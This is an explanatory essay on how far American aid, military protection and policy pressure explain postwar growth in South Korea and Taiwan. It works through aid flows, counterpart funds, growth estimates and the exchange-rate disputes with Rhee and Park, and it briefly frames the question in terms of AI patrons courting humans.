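# South Korea and Taiwan: how far American patronage explains their prosperity, and whether AI patrons could do the same for humans

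## What happened in South Korea and Taiwan, and what needs explaining?

South Korea and Taiwan were very poor in the 1950s and are now rich. Both had been Japanese colonies, and by the end of the 1940s each faced a Communist rival that meant to take it over. Over the following decades, the United States armed them, gave them aid and bought their exports. Economists and historians have long argued over how much of their later prosperity came from this American support and how much came from what the two countries did themselves.

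The case also comes up in debates about AI, because it is the favourable example of being courted by a great power. Some people hope that if powerful AI systems, or the states that lead in AI, compete for human support, the humans they court will fare as well as South Koreans and Taiwanese did.

### From Japanese colonies to American clients

Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910, and it tied both colonies closely to its economy. Wu's *The High Rate of Growth in Postwar Taiwan* describes how Taiwan sold almost all its sugar to Japan, where a tariff kept out Javanese sugar that cost about half as much to produce. Korea also traded heavily, with exports in 1940 equal to 31 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year), according to earlier research cited in Irwin's *From Hermit Kingdom to Miracle on the Han* (2021). Japan's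 defeat in 1945 ended the empire and its protected market.

The United States and the Soviet Union then divided Korea between them. The Communist North had most of the peninsula's industry and natural resources, while the American-backed South was mainly farmland. Syngman Rhee became the South's president in 1948. On 25 June 1950 the North invaded, and three years of war left Korea still divided and the South destitute. Irwin quotes the scholars Wade and Kim, who later wrote that in 1953 few countries had "fewer ostensible prospects for broad, rapid and prolonged economic development".

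Taiwan came under China's Nationalist government in 1945. The government's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was fighting a civil war against Mao Zedong's Communists on the mainland. The Nationalists drew on the island's resources for that war and printed money to cover the resulting shortfall, and by Wu's account prices rose about 9,000-fold between September 1946 and December 1949. Chiang lost the war and retreated to Taiwan at the end of 1949. About a million people came with him, more than half of them soldiers, though a CIA memorandum, *Economic Progress in Taiwan* (1968), puts the total at two million. Mao planned to invade, and American and British intelligence agencies judged that the island could not hold out without foreign air support.

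The war in Korea changed that within days. On 27 June 1950 President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to prevent an invasion, and American aid began to arrive. A British consular report from Taiwan that July compared the outbreak of the war to a "Deus ex Machina".

The American commitment outlasted the fighting. Through the 1950s aid paid for most of what South Korea imported, and the United States financed nearly all the weapons of Chiang's army of 600,000. Neither ruler wanted this help mainly to develop the economy. Rhee's slogan was "march north for unification", and Chiang was set on recovering the mainland. Washington opposed both plans. According to Wu, Taiwan's finance minister reported as late as January 1960 that more than 80 percent of the central government's budget went to the military.

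### The growth record

Around 1960, income per head was lower in South Korea than in North Korea. Irwin writes that South Koreans lived little better in 1959 than in 1945, and that many people almost regarded the country as a failed state.

Taiwan's GDP per head was US$140 in 1959, the lowest figure in the official series that CEIC's *Taiwan GDP per Capita* reproduces from 1951 onwards. Taiwan had devalued its currency in November 1958, though, and a devaluation shrinks incomes measured in dollars without making people poorer to the same degree. Comparisons that adjust for local prices are steadier. On Wu's figures, Taiwan's income per head in 1960 was 41 percent of Japan's, 43 percent of Mexico's and 18 percent of Britain's. Its factory wages were about a quarter of Mexico's and did not overtake them until the mid-1980s.

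Exports then grew rapidly. South Korea exported 0.7 percent of its GDP in 1959, about 10 percent a decade later and 20 percent by the early 1970s. Taiwan's exports started from a higher share and grew earlier. *How Economic Ideas Led to Taiwan's Shift to Export Promotion* (Irwin 2021) shows that they never passed 10 percent of GDP in the 1950s and were mostly sugar and rice. The CIA estimated that they had reached 18.5 percent of national product by 1966, about double the 1960 share, and they rose steeply after the mid-1960s. Sugar and rice fell from 74 percent of Taiwan's exports in 1957 to 23 percent in 1962, while textiles and other manufactures took their place.

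Incomes rose with exports. Taiwan's output grew by more than 9 percent a year between 1959 and 1967, roughly twice the average for poor countries at the time, and by 1967 real income per head was more than 50 percent higher than in 1960. The growth after 1960 stands out for how long it lasted. A few such years would be easier to explain, especially in a place recovering from war, but Wu treats the post-war recovery as a separate episode. Irwin cites a comparison of fast-growing countries by Pritchett and colleagues in which Taiwan's acceleration begins in 1962 and lasts 32 years. By Wu's ranking, Taiwan's GDP per head grew faster than any other country's between 1960 and 2000, and South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore also grew very fast.

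Taiwan's headline figure is GDP per head, and South Korea's is gross national income (GNI) per head. GDP measures production inside a country, while GNI measures what its residents earn, including from abroad (The Korea Times, 2026). Taiwan's GDP per head was US$39,515 in 2025, according to the Ministry of Labor's *主要經濟指標* (main economic indicators), and South Korea's GNI per head was US$36,963. The Bank of Korea expects South Korea's figure to pass US$40,000 for the first time in 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's GNI per capita to exceed $40,000 for 1st time in 2026*), and by October the finance ministry was calling that almost certain (Lee, 2026, *Chip exports drive Korea's Q3 growth to 1%, triple BOK forecast*).

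Measured by GNI alone, Taiwan overtook South Korea in 2025. The Bank of Korea attributed this to Taiwan's semiconductor boom and to exchange rates (*Bank of Korea Announces Preliminary Results for Q4 2025*, The Asia Business Daily). The gap is likely to widen. Taiwan's statistics office now forecasts growth of 13.28 percent for 2026, the fastest in 48 years, with GDP per head of US$46,767 in 2026 and US$50,779 in 2027. Demand for AI and cloud computing is behind much of this growth, according to 黃 (2026), *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元*. Part of the rise from $140 is due to inflation in the dollar, but a country with less than half of Japan's income in 1960 now has a higher income than Japan.

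### Patrons, clients and two ways to industrialise

A *patron* is a powerful state that gives aid, arms or trade to a weaker state, its *client*, which depends on them. In the 1950s Taiwan's exports paid for only about 60 percent of its imports, and the United States, its patron, covered the rest. A *frontline state* is a client on the border of the rival bloc, whose loss the patron would count as a defeat. South Korea was a frontline state, with a hostile army just across the ceasefire line.

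*Leverage* is one side's ability to change the other's policy by threatening to withhold something the other needs. The United States used it in the early 1960s, when it held back aid to make South Korea's new military government devalue the currency. Clients can have leverage too. American forces in Korea needed won to spend locally, and under a 1950 agreement Rhee's government advanced them the won and was repaid in dollars. The stronger the won, the more dollars the government received. In Irwin's illustration, it received $10,000 for 100,000 won at a rate of 10 won to the dollar, but only $5,000 at a rate of 20. American advisers repeatedly asked for a more realistic rate, and for years Rhee refused while the aid kept coming.

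*Import substitution* means industrialising by replacing imports with domestic goods protected from foreign competition. From May 1950 Taiwan banned foreign textiles or put high tariffs on them, so that local mills would spin and weave imported raw cotton. Cotton goods fell from 8 percent of the island's imports in 1951 to under 1 percent in 1954. But by 1952 the mills had filled the home market, and at the prevailing exchange rate their cloth was too expensive to sell abroad. Historians disagree about how far such measures were planned. Irwin thinks officials in both countries were mostly improvising to save scarce dollars.

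*Export promotion* means industrialising by making it profitable for firms to sell abroad. In 1965 South Korean exporters could borrow at 6.5 percent when the ordinary commercial rate was 16.5 percent.

In a *developmental state*, a capable bureaucracy works with private firms to change what the economy produces. South Korea under Park Chung-hee, the general who seized power in 1961, is the usual example. Every month from February 1965 until his assassination in October 1979, Park chaired a meeting of ministers, bankers and company heads. The companies reported obstacles to their exports, and the officials had to remove them.

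### The competing explanations

In 1968, CIA analysts credited Taiwan's progress to several causes, including a stable government and currency, encouragement of private investment, American aid, and what the Japanese had built. Later writers have added other causes and disagreed about how much each one mattered.

American patronage could have helped in four ways. Aid paid for food, raw materials and machinery that neither country could afford. American officials pressed both governments to change their economic policies, and sometimes made funding conditional on those changes. American consumers bought the two countries' exports, and the American military placed orders for its wars in Asia. American forces also kept invaders out, and without them there might have been no separate economy to grow in either place.

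Fear is a less obvious possible explanation. Rulers who expected an invasion, or doubted that their patron would stay, had reason to build an economy that could support an army on its own. On this account, the threat drove economic growth, and American generosity may even have weakened the threat's effect.

Other explanations focus on domestic causes: what the two societies inherited from Japanese rule, land reform, and the decisions of Korean and Taiwanese officials. The importance of each cause may differ between the two places. In two studies published in September 2021, Irwin argues that American pressure played a large part in South Korea's turn to exports, while the ideas of a few economists played the main part in Taiwan's.

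### What "explained by patronage" means

How far patronage explains the growth depends on what would have happened without it, which is called the *counterfactual*. The fact that both countries grew rich after heavy American spending does not show that the spending caused their growth. The aid might even have slowed it. Irwin argues that Rhee had a perverse incentive to keep his economy weak so that the aid would continue, and that Chiang's government cared little about exports as long as American money covered the shortfall.

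Nobody can observe how the 1950s would have gone under different conditions, so people look for close comparisons. Wu offers one that starts earlier. In 1897 Japan let the residents of Taiwan choose between staying and returning to China, and fewer than 0.3 percent left. Wu imagines two brothers with equal incomes, one who stays and one who returns to Fujian, the province across the strait. Equal incomes are a reasonable assumption because people had moved freely between the two places and would have gone wherever the living was better. By 1938 average income in Taiwan was 2.3 times that in Fujian, and by 1980 it was about five times.

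We can learn something about Japanese rule by comparing Taiwan with Fujian in 1938. The fivefold gap in 1980 is much harder to interpret, because by then Fujian had spent three decades under Communist government and Taiwan had spent them with American support, and the gap reflects both. Comparing North and South Korea has the same problem, because they differed in their economic systems as well as their patrons, and the North had patrons of its own. Comparing South Korea and Taiwan with other American clients avoids that problem, but those countries differed in many other ways.

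The effect of American patronage also depends on which part of it we imagine removing. Without the Seventh Fleet in 1950, Beijing would probably have ended up governing Taiwan. If the United States had sent the fleet but no economic aid, Taiwan would have remained separate but poorer, and it might have had to start exporting sooner. So one can believe that military protection was decisive and still doubt that economic aid did much.

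Timing is a further complication. Suppose that without American help Taiwan would have grown at the same 6 percent a year, but started five years later. At any date during the boom it would have been about a quarter poorer than it was, a real loss but a small one compared with never taking off at all.

The causes may not divide into shares. If Taiwan needed both protection from invasion and an exchange rate at which its factories could sell abroad, then removing either one would have removed most of the growth. Each would then explain most of it, and it would make no sense to credit 60 percent to the Americans and 40 percent to the Taiwanese.

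## How much American aid came, and what did it do?

Between 1946 and 1975 the United States committed about $69 billion of aid to South Korea and $42 billion to Taiwan, in 2011 dollars. Gray (2014), in *U.S. Aid and Uneven Development in East Asia*, notes that all of Latin America and the Caribbean received about as much as South Korea. South Korea and Taiwan together received about 15 percent of all American aid in those three decades.

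Much of the American aid was military. South Korea's economic aid alone equaled 60 percent of the Latin American total, and Taiwan's equaled 28 percent. Taiwan received nearly $4 billion in the prices of the time between 1950 and 1967, according to Lee and Chang's *US Aid and Taiwan* (2014). About 60 percent was military, and 90 percent was given rather than lent. South Korea received more than $6 billion in economic aid and $7 billion in military aid between 1945 and the late 1970s, according to the foreword to Krueger's *The Developmental Role of the Foreign Sector and Aid* (1979).

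These were large sums for small economies. Lee and Chang put all aid to Taiwan at about 12 percent of its GDP over the period, and their figures imply that economic aid alone was about 4.6 percent. The share was higher in the early 1950s, when aid was larger and the economy smaller. Krueger estimates that economic aid to South Korea in the mid-1950s was around 10 percent of gross national product (GNP, an older measure close to GDP).

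Lee Kye Woo, an economist at South Korea's KDI School, doubts that the amount of aid mattered much. In the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Korea's Economy* (2015), Lee finds that of 60 countries that were poor in the 1960s, 50 received more aid relative to GDP than South Korea did between 1965 and 1995. But South Korea received most of its American economic aid before 1965, so the comparison leaves out the years of heaviest support.

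### Following an aid dollar

Most of the aid arrived as goods. Choi's *Evolution of Aid-depending Economy and Search for Self-sustaining Economy* (2007) shows that from 1953 to 1960 about a quarter of South Korea's aid went to particular projects, such as railways. The rest paid for commodities that firms and households needed, such as fertiliser and raw cotton. Taiwan's aid had a similar mix overall, though the share going to projects rose from 16 percent in 1951 to nearly 45 percent in 1959.

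Suppose the United States gave South Korea $100 worth of industrial raw materials in 1959. Hong and Ryu (2020), in *Foreign Assistance and Economic Development in Korea*, reconstruct the procedure from American archives. The Korean government asked Washington for the goods, and once Washington agreed, the Bank of Korea auctioned the right to import them. The winning firm paid the bank the official rate of 500 hwan (the Korean currency of the time) per dollar, plus a tax. Firms competed by offering to pay more tax, which averaged 361 hwan per dollar for the winners, so the firm paid about 86,000 hwan in total.

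The American aid agency then paid $100 to the foreign supplier, who shipped the materials to Korea. Koreans never held the dollars. The importer still got a bargain, because dollars earned by exporters were trading for about 400 hwan more than the average winning bid.

The firm's payment included 36,000 hwan in tax. The other 50,000 went into a *counterpart fund*, which is local currency raised by selling aid goods and then spent by the recipient government, usually with the donor's consent. Krueger warns that counting both the $100 of materials and the 50,000 hwan as gifts counts the same aid twice. Only the materials added to what Koreans could use, since the fund shifted purchasing power from the buyers of the goods to the government.

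That shift mattered a great deal to the government's budget. On Choi's figures, the counterpart fund supplied 12 percent of revenue in 1953, 53 percent in 1957 and 35 percent in 1960. Between 1954 and 1960, 32 percent of the fund went to defence and 45 percent to public investment and lending, according to K-Developedia, a South Korean online development archive. American officials could veto the spending, which, as Krueger notes, gave them a part in almost every economic decision the Korean government made.

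Taiwan reopened its own counterpart account in June 1951 and managed it jointly with the Americans. By December 1964, counterpart money made up 72 percent of all deposits at the island's central bank.

Some of the goods were food, shipped under Public Law 480, an American law for disposing of farm surpluses abroad. In South Korea this food equalled about 9 percent of the domestic harvest, and in Taiwan it made up about a quarter of economic aid. It kept people fed, though K-Developedia notes that it also distorted food prices and gave Korean farmers less reason to grow more.

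South Korea's government wanted more of the aid to go to equipment and construction. American officials wanted to send commodities, which would hold down prices, and they prevailed. Machinery made up only 7 percent of South Korea's imports between 1953 and 1960, while fertiliser made up 18 percent and raw cotton 9 percent. Industry grew around these supplies, and by 1957 food and textile firms, many of them processing imported wheat, sugar and cotton, accounted for 66 percent of the value added in South Korean manufacturing. In Taiwan, 73 percent of aid goods were raw materials, 21 percent were machinery and other capital goods, and 6 percent were consumer goods.

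Aid accounted for an average of 73 percent of South Korea's imports in the 1950s, according to Choi. K-Developedia gives 85 percent for 1953–61, but in Choi's table the share reached that level only in 1957, the peak year. Taiwan earned more from its own exports than South Korea did. Taiwan Review's *Economic Milestones* (1965) reports that aid paid for about 36 percent of the island's imports and covered about 80 percent of its trade deficit. Gray gives nearly the same share of the deficit for 1951–65.

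The money for projects went mainly into infrastructure. Taiwan's state enterprises received 92 percent of the aid programme's dollar loans between 1950 and 1963, and 40 percent of their share went to electricity. Fertiliser plants also borrowed heavily, because rice and sugar, then the island's main exports, depended on fertiliser. In South Korea more than a third of the project money went into railways. Aid also built a fertiliser plant at Chungju and repaired the Hwachon hydroelectric station, which the war had badly damaged. By the end of the 1950s much of the country's transport network was almost back to its pre-war condition.

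Training cost far less. The main American aid agencies spent only about 1 percent of their Korean budget on education, and half of that went to universities. Taiwan sent nearly 3,000 engineers, technicians and other staff abroad to train under the aid programme.

### The savings gap and the foreign exchange gap

In the 1950s many economists thought that poor countries were poor mainly because they lacked machines, buildings and other capital. Krueger, in *Aid in the Development Process*, traces this belief partly to the success of the Marshall Plan in Europe and partly to the Harrod-Domar model, in which growth depends on investment. In its simplest form, the model is:

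growth rate = (home saving + aid) ÷ *k*

Saving and aid are shares of national output, and together they pay for investment. *k* is the number of dollars of investment needed to raise yearly output by one dollar. This version assumes that old machines don't wear out.

A country has a *savings gap* when its people save less than it needs to invest. South Korea's gap was wide, with domestic saving that Irwin (2021) describes as virtually nonexistent. A country can also have a *foreign exchange gap*, which means that its exports earn too few dollars to pay for the imports it needs. Saving more does not necessarily close this gap. A Korean firm with plenty of hwan in the bank might still have been unable to buy a generator, because foreign manufacturers wanted dollars.

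The wider of the two gaps, in saving or in foreign currency, limits growth. A country might save 13 percent of its output but have to import half of its investment goods. If its exports leave it with dollars worth only 1 percent of output to spend on equipment, it can invest just 2 percent, and it cannot turn the rest of its saving into machines. Aid in dollars narrows both gaps because it adds to the resources available for investment and pays for imports.

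A hypothetical country saves 5 percent of its output and receives aid worth another 8 percent. If all the aid adds to investment, *k* is 3, and dollars are not the limiting factor, the country invests 13 percent of output and grows by 4.3 percent a year. Without the aid, it would invest 5 percent and grow by 1.7 percent. If its population were growing by 2 or 3 percent a year, income per person would rise with the aid and fall without it.

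But people and governments might have saved more without aid, in which case some of it merely replaced their own saving. The table shows how much this changes the answer.

| Case | Home saving (% of output) | Aid (% of output) | Growth per year | Output after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With aid | 5 | 8 | 4.3% | 153 |
| No aid, saving unchanged | 5 | 0 | 1.7% | 118 |
| No aid, extra saving replaces half of it | 9 | 0 | 3.0% | 134 |
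| No aid, extra saving replaces all of it | 13 | 0 | 4.3% | 153 |

Aid accounts for most of the country's growth in the second row and none of it in the last. All four cases use the same model and the same value of *k*, and differ only in what the country would have done for itself.

Some critics of aid think displacement does lasting damage. An essay published by the Foundation for Economic Education argues that a society develops useful habits and institutions by building up its own resources, and misses out on them when the resources come free from abroad.

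There is good reason to think that aid displaced some domestic saving in South Korea. Krueger, drawing on earlier work by Cole and Lyman, says the American and South Korean governments often began negotiations with a target growth rate and a fixed military budget, then calculated how much aid was needed to fill the gap. More saving would have meant less aid, so Rhee's incentive to keep the economy weak was also an incentive to keep saving low. Krueger finds that his government made little effort to raise it.

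Full displacement is hard to believe, though. Aid was worth about a tenth of GNP, and Gray notes that South Korean living standards did not return to their Second World War level until 1957. Replacing all the aid by cutting consumption would have meant taking food and clothing from very poor people.

South Korea's army grew from 570,000 soldiers at the ceasefire to 720,000 in 1957, and defence and the police took 46 percent of government spending in 1955. Without American money, the country could not have kept an army of that size, and some of the cuts would have fallen on the army rather than on investment. So part of the economic aid was in effect paying for defence, which the United States wanted as much as South Korea did.

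### How much growth did the aid add?

The best-known estimate for Taiwan is by Neil Jacoby, an American economist who had served on President Eisenhower's Council of Economic Advisers. The US Agency for International Development (AID) asked him to evaluate its Taiwan programme when it was closing its mission there in 1965, and his report became the book *U.S. Aid to Taiwan* (1966). Jacoby had to explain growth that averaged 7.6 percent a year from 1951 (Hamilton 1969, in *Book Reviews*).

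Jacoby concluded that aid had more than doubled the growth of Taiwan's GNP and quadrupled the growth of GNP per head, and that without it Taiwan would have taken thirty years longer to reach its 1964 living standards. These estimates are consistent with each other. At 3.5 percent growth a year, the economy would have needed about 28 years to expand as much as it did in the 13 years to 1964, and population growth would have delayed the rise in living standards further.

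Such a large effect is hard to explain by investment alone. Economic aid averaged about 4.6 percent of Taiwan's GDP. With *k* at 3, that would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth even if none of it displaced domestic saving, while Jacoby's conclusion implies about four points. For that, every dollar of aid would have had to raise yearly output by nearly 90 cents, an implausibly high return.

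So Jacoby's figure makes sense only if aid did much more than add to investment. It could have relieved a shortage of dollars that was holding back the whole economy, or improved policy. Jacoby credited American officials with actively influencing economic policy. Lee and Chang object that he saw the programme from the American side and overlooked how much Taiwan's government made its own choices. For instance, the government refused to privatise the Taiwan Fertilizer Company when American officials asked it to.

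According to Lee and Chang, the economist Liang Kuo-shu reached a much smaller number. Liang applied the Harrod-Domar model to 1953–69, counting the saving and foreign exchange that aid supplied, and attributed about 20 percent of Taiwan's growth to aid. That is close to the result of the simple calculation above. Liang's estimate seems more reasonable as a measure of what the aid money bought. It leaves out whatever aid did for stability and policy, so the full effect could have been larger, but displacement would reduce it.

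Krueger judged that aid was "essential" to any significant growth in South Korea's income per head in the 1950s. She did not estimate how fast the economy would have grown without it, because she thought too many things had changed at once for a precise figure. By her figures, investment in 1953–57 was 11.9 percent of available resources, including aid. If aid was 10 percent of GNP, investment was about 13 percent, so aid equalled roughly three-quarters of investment.

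Krueger's figures show that aid paid for most of the investment that took place, but not how much the government would have managed to fund without aid. She also found that South Korea was hardly trying to save, so it might have funded more of that investment itself.

AID also helped to pay for Krueger's research, which was part of a joint project by Harvard and the Korea Development Institute, a South Korean research centre. Both of the best-known favourable judgments therefore come from work the aid agency funded. That is a reason for some caution, though Krueger was also critical of the programme and thought neither government had been clear about what the aid was for. In the foreword to her book, the institute's president, Mahn Je Kim, and Harvard's Edward Mason called it a commonplace that the receiving country is overwhelmingly responsible for its own growth or lack of it.

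Kim and Kim (2011) are more critical in *Modularization of Korea's development experience*, a later study from the KDI School, the institute's graduate school. They call aid "invaluable" for the country's survival in the years after 1945, but find its longer-term effect harder to judge because corruption took hold in a government that depended on aid and hindered reform.

### What happened to the companies that got the aid

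Aid dollars were cheap, so a government could easily have given them to its friends, and many historians think South Korea's did. If so, aid would have rewarded political connections and left the economy with weaker companies.

Hong and Ryu tested this with daily auction reports from the US National Archives, which cover 2,112 firms over the whole of 1959. On average a firm bid three or four times that year and won about half the time. Bigger firms, which might be expected to have better connections, did not win more often than small ones or pay less per dollar. They gained more in total because they bid more often.

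The researchers then looked for the same firms in a 1973 survey of large companies. Firms that had gained more from cheap aid dollars in 1959 were more likely to have survived. In the early 1970s they also had higher sales, more assets and more workers, after allowing for their industry, their age and how much capital they had in 1959. They were not clearly more profitable.

The auctions for aid dollars look fairer than their reputation suggests, at least in 1959. But until the 1958 financial year, the cotton spinners' association received aid dollars at the official rate without bidding and shared them among its members. Critics at the time called this favouritism.

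The evidence on growth is weaker. An ambitious, well-run firm would probably have bid more often in 1959 and grown faster afterwards, with or without aid. Data on firms' capital and age cannot rule this out. Hong and Ryu also compare firms with one another, so if the winners grew partly by taking customers from the losers, the economy as a whole gained less than the winners did. The study does make it hard to argue that the aid simply disappeared into unproductive companies.

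### Growth sped up as aid fell

South Korea grew fastest after American aid had begun to fall, which is not what we would expect if aid caused the growth. Aid peaked at $374 million in 1957 and had fallen to $232 million by 1960. The economy grew by only 3.7 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, compared with 8.6 percent a year from the start of Park's government until 1979. Taiwan grew quickly while it received aid, but it kept growing quickly after the economic programme ended in June 1965.

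Part of the answer for Taiwan is that growth brought the aid to an end. The *Yager Telegram*, sent by American officials in Taiwan, proposed a burst of aid over four or five years to make the island's growth self-sustaining, so that it would need only military aid and surplus food. When the State Department announced in May 1964 that the programme would close, it gave Taiwan's rapid growth as the reason. Aid can fall while growth stays high because donors may withdraw it once a country can grow without it.

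South Korea does not fit this explanation. The United States began to replace grants with loans in the late 1950s, while South Korea was still very poor. As aid fell, growth dropped from 8.8 percent in 1957 to 5.5 percent in 1958 and 2.3 percent in 1960. Choi blames the aid cuts, because factories that processed imported materials could no longer get enough of them. But the government was also restricting the money supply to stop inflation, and Krueger thinks both played a part.

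Defenders of aid also point out that its most important effects, such as preventing collapse, would not show up as fast growth at the time. A country that avoids famine and financial breakdown may grow slowly, but it is far better placed to grow later. South Korea could not feed itself after the war, and even critics of the aid programme accept that it prevented mass hunger.

In Taiwan the danger was a return of the hyperinflation of the late 1940s. A currency reform in June 1949 had slowed the rise in prices, but the government was still running large deficits to pay for its army. It covered them partly by selling gold and foreign currency, and by early 1951 its reserves were dangerously low. An American government paper in State Department records judged that only an increase in aid had prevented serious inflation. Aid put more goods on the market, and when the government sold those goods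 it took in money that it would otherwise have had to print.

In the 1950s, aid also paid for much of the electricity supply, railways and ports that factories needed to expand in the 1960s. Krueger adds that because nearly all of South Korea's early aid came as grants, the country entered the 1960s with very little debt. It could then borrow heavily from foreign banks as aid declined, and she doubts that it could have borrowed nearly as much if the earlier aid had been loans.

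These replies answer the objection that aid was useless, but they explain less convincingly why growth took off when it did. Once we allow for long delays, we could credit aid with almost any later success. South Vietnam also received more American aid than either South Korea or Taiwan but had no comparable boom.

The delays also don't explain why factories began to sell abroad. In 1957 South Korea received $374 million in aid and exported goods worth only $22 million. It already had textile mills, and aid kept them supplied with cotton, but they sold nearly all their cloth at home. More cotton and electricity would have let them make more cloth, but would not have given them a reason to export it.

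## Did American pressure cause the turn to exports?

South Korean mills sold their cloth at home in the 1950s because they would have lost money selling it abroad. The won was *overvalued*, meaning its official price in dollars was higher than a market would have paid. In 1957 the official rate was 50 won to the dollar, while Irwin cites estimates of 80 to 100 for a realistic rate. (These rates are in the won introduced in 1962, each worth ten of the hwan used in the 1950s.) A mill that spent 8,000 won making cloth that sold abroad for $100 would have got back 5,000 won at the official rate.

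South Korea's exports fell from $40 million in 1953 to $16 million in 1958, when imports cost $370 million. American advisers kept urging Rhee to devalue the currency, but most of his reasons to refuse came from the money America was providing.

### How aid rewarded an overvalued won

One reason was that Rhee's government advanced won to American forces, which repaid it in dollars at the official exchange rate. Halving the won's official value would have halved the dollars the government received for each advance. Inflation of about 30 percent a year made the arrangement more attractive, because a given sum of won bought less and less in Korean shops but earned the same number of dollars until the rate changed.

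Import licences were the other reason. At the 1957 rate an importer with a licence could buy $1,000 for 50,000 won and bring in goods worth 80,000 to 100,000 won at a realistic rate. That is a profit of 60 to 100 percent before import duties, which averaged 40 to 45 percent and took back part of it. The government chose who got the dollars, and the businessmen it favoured paid kickbacks to Rhee's Liberal Party. Edwin Cronk, the senior American economic adviser in Korea from 1956 to 1960, recalled that anyone lucky enough to get a permit became "an instant millionaire". (The auctions that Hong and Ryu found to be fairly open covered aid dollars in 1959, near the end of Rhee's rule.)

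The overvalued won cost the government money, because importers paid for aid goods at the official rate and so put fewer won into the counterpart fund. Rhee accepted that loss, and the importers kept much of what the government gave up.

Licences also discouraged Korean businessmen from learning to export. The economists Jones and SaKong, quoted by Irwin, point out that someone who can double his money in a few months through privileged access to dollars has little reason to do the hard work of finding customers abroad.

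### Rhee holds out

Rhee could put pressure on the Americans too. In October 1954 his government stopped advancing hwan to American forces, which needed the money for their expenses in Korea. Under existing agreements the United States repaid these advances at 254 hwan to the dollar, but Rhee wanted 180, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, Korea, Volume XV, Part 2*. His rate would have given his government 41 percent more dollars for the same hwan.

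The Americans found other ways to pay their bills. They sold petroleum for local currency and paid their Korean employees in dollars. Embassy officials reported that the advances resumed once Rhee saw "we meant business" (U.S. State Department telegram). By mid-November his finance minister had accepted a rate of 254 for the summer's advances and 310 for later ones (another State Department telegram). On 17 November the two governments initialled an agreement on up to $700 million of military and economic aid for that fiscal year. Rhee had planned to appeal to the nation for the 180 rate but dropped the idea that morning. Two of his ministers told the Americans privately that they were relieved and that the whole cabinet knew the president's economic views were "fantastic" (State Department records).

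Rhee won the next dispute. In July 1955 American negotiators proposed an exchange rate of 700 hwan to the dollar that would adjust automatically whenever wholesale prices in Seoul changed by 25 percent. The head of the Korean delegation expressed "astonishment and shock", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*. In *Letter From President Rhee to the Assistant Secretary of State*, Rhee complained that market prices had doubled each time the Americans doubled the price of the dollar, and asked why Japan could have a fixed rate when Korea could not. He wrote that he would have to call his delegates home unless the policy changed.

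Devaluation does raise prices by making imports more expensive, as Rhee argued, but it cannot have been the main cause of Korean inflation, because prices also kept rising while the official rate was unchanged. *The Formation of Initial Conditions of Export-Oriented Industrialization in ROK* (Kou, 2016) uses documents from both governments to show that in August 1955 the United States nevertheless accepted a fixed rate that overvalued the Korean currency, in return for a promise from Rhee's government to stabilise prices. American officials then put off exchange-rate reform for several years because they thought this arrangement gave the Koreans a reason to control inflation.

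Cronk came to regret this patience. "We could have been tougher, much tougher," he said. He thought the Americans should have told Rhee that they would cut the aid programme to a minimum unless he changed the rate.

In 1957 Congress decided to spend less on foreign aid, which began the decline in aid to South Korea. Kou finds that congressional pressure then forced the Eisenhower administration to demand exchange-rate reform. In January 1960 the American embassy simply began to repay its expenses at 65 won to the dollar instead of 50. Rhee's government made that the official rate a month later. Soon afterwards, student protests over a rigged election drove Rhee from office.

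### The Dillon letter

The Democratic Party, which won the election of July 1960, needed less persuading. It had long called the official exchange rate a "disguised subsidy" to Rhee's friends. The new prime minister, Chang Myŏn, also badly wanted American backing.

On 25 October 1960 Douglas Dillon, the US under secretary of state, offered Chang's government $35 million if it devalued the won and raised transport and electricity charges, among other things, by 1 March 1961. The offer included $20 million to help with the effects of devaluation, $10 million to buy American farm products and so hold down food prices, and $5 million to support defence. Making aid depend on the recipient's adopting named policies is called *conditionality*. The government met the deadline, moving the rate from 65 to 100 won to the dollar in January and to 130 in February. The black-market price of dollars fell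 from 150 percent above the official price to about 30 percent above it.

Prices rose 15 percent in the first two months of 1961, and industrial output fell because factories depended on cheap imported materials. Protesters returned to the streets. On 16 May the army overthrew the government, which had been in office for nine months and was the client that had complied most willingly with American advice. The coup had other causes, including the government's divisions and its reputation for incompetence, but a former official recalled that the cabinet was so occupied with Dillon's conditions that it had no time for political demands at home.

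Hardly anyone had expected devaluation to start an export boom. Yoo, an economist whose studies Irwin relies on, found no newspaper report from the time in which the Democratic Party promised that devaluation would bring more exports or jobs. The party wanted to stop the corrupt trade in cheap dollars.

### Park gives way

Park Chung-hee also wanted to end Korea's dependence on the United States, and at first he planned to do so by producing more of the country's imports at home. His government's five-year plan of 1961 called for heavy industry. American advisers thought this was a mistake for a country with many unskilled workers and very little capital. They refused to pay for a steel mill and blocked a possible West German loan for it. In June 1962 Park's government froze every bank account in the country, hoping to direct idle cash into state projects. The Americans withheld aid until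 it unfroze the accounts, which it soon did.

American officials had prepared for such contests. In June 1961 a presidential task force recommended paying development aid in instalments, so that officials could withhold one whenever the Koreans broke an agreement. Development grants were falling anyway, from $178 million in 1961 to $92.5 million in 1962.

Meanwhile Park's government was spending more than it raised in taxes. Inflation reached nearly 30 percent in 1963 while the exchange rate stayed at 130 won to the dollar, so the currency became overvalued again. Imports rose from $316 million in 1961 to $560 million in 1963. Foreign currency reserves halved in eighteen months, to $107 million in September 1963. Poor harvests in 1962 and 1963 brought the country close to famine. Park's officials responded much as Rhee's had, by tightening import controls and introducing new multiple exchange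 rates.

Samuel Berger, the American ambassador in Seoul, and James Killen, a former labour negotiator who ran the aid mission there, took advantage of this weakness. When Park announced in March 1963 that a referendum would decide whether the army stayed in power, Berger suspended aid. A few weeks later Park withdrew the plan and scheduled an election. Killen held back economic aid, including food, until the government agreed in April to reduce its deficit and dismantle its trade controls. By July the government was breaking that agreement, and Killen got permission to stop a payment of $15 million.

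Park narrowly won the presidential election in October. In a campaign book he wrote that Korea was only nominally independent and that its government would have to close at once if American aid stopped. In January 1964 the embassy told Washington it was pushing the Koreans towards a stabilisation programme, a settlement with Japan and a devaluation. At the end of March Berger and Killen held up another instalment of aid. They offered $30 million and 250,000 tons of wheat if Korea devalued and adopted a flexible rate. The Koreans agreed at the end of April, and on 3 May 1964 the rate went from 130 to 255 won to the dollar. The Americans had asked for 285 or even 300.

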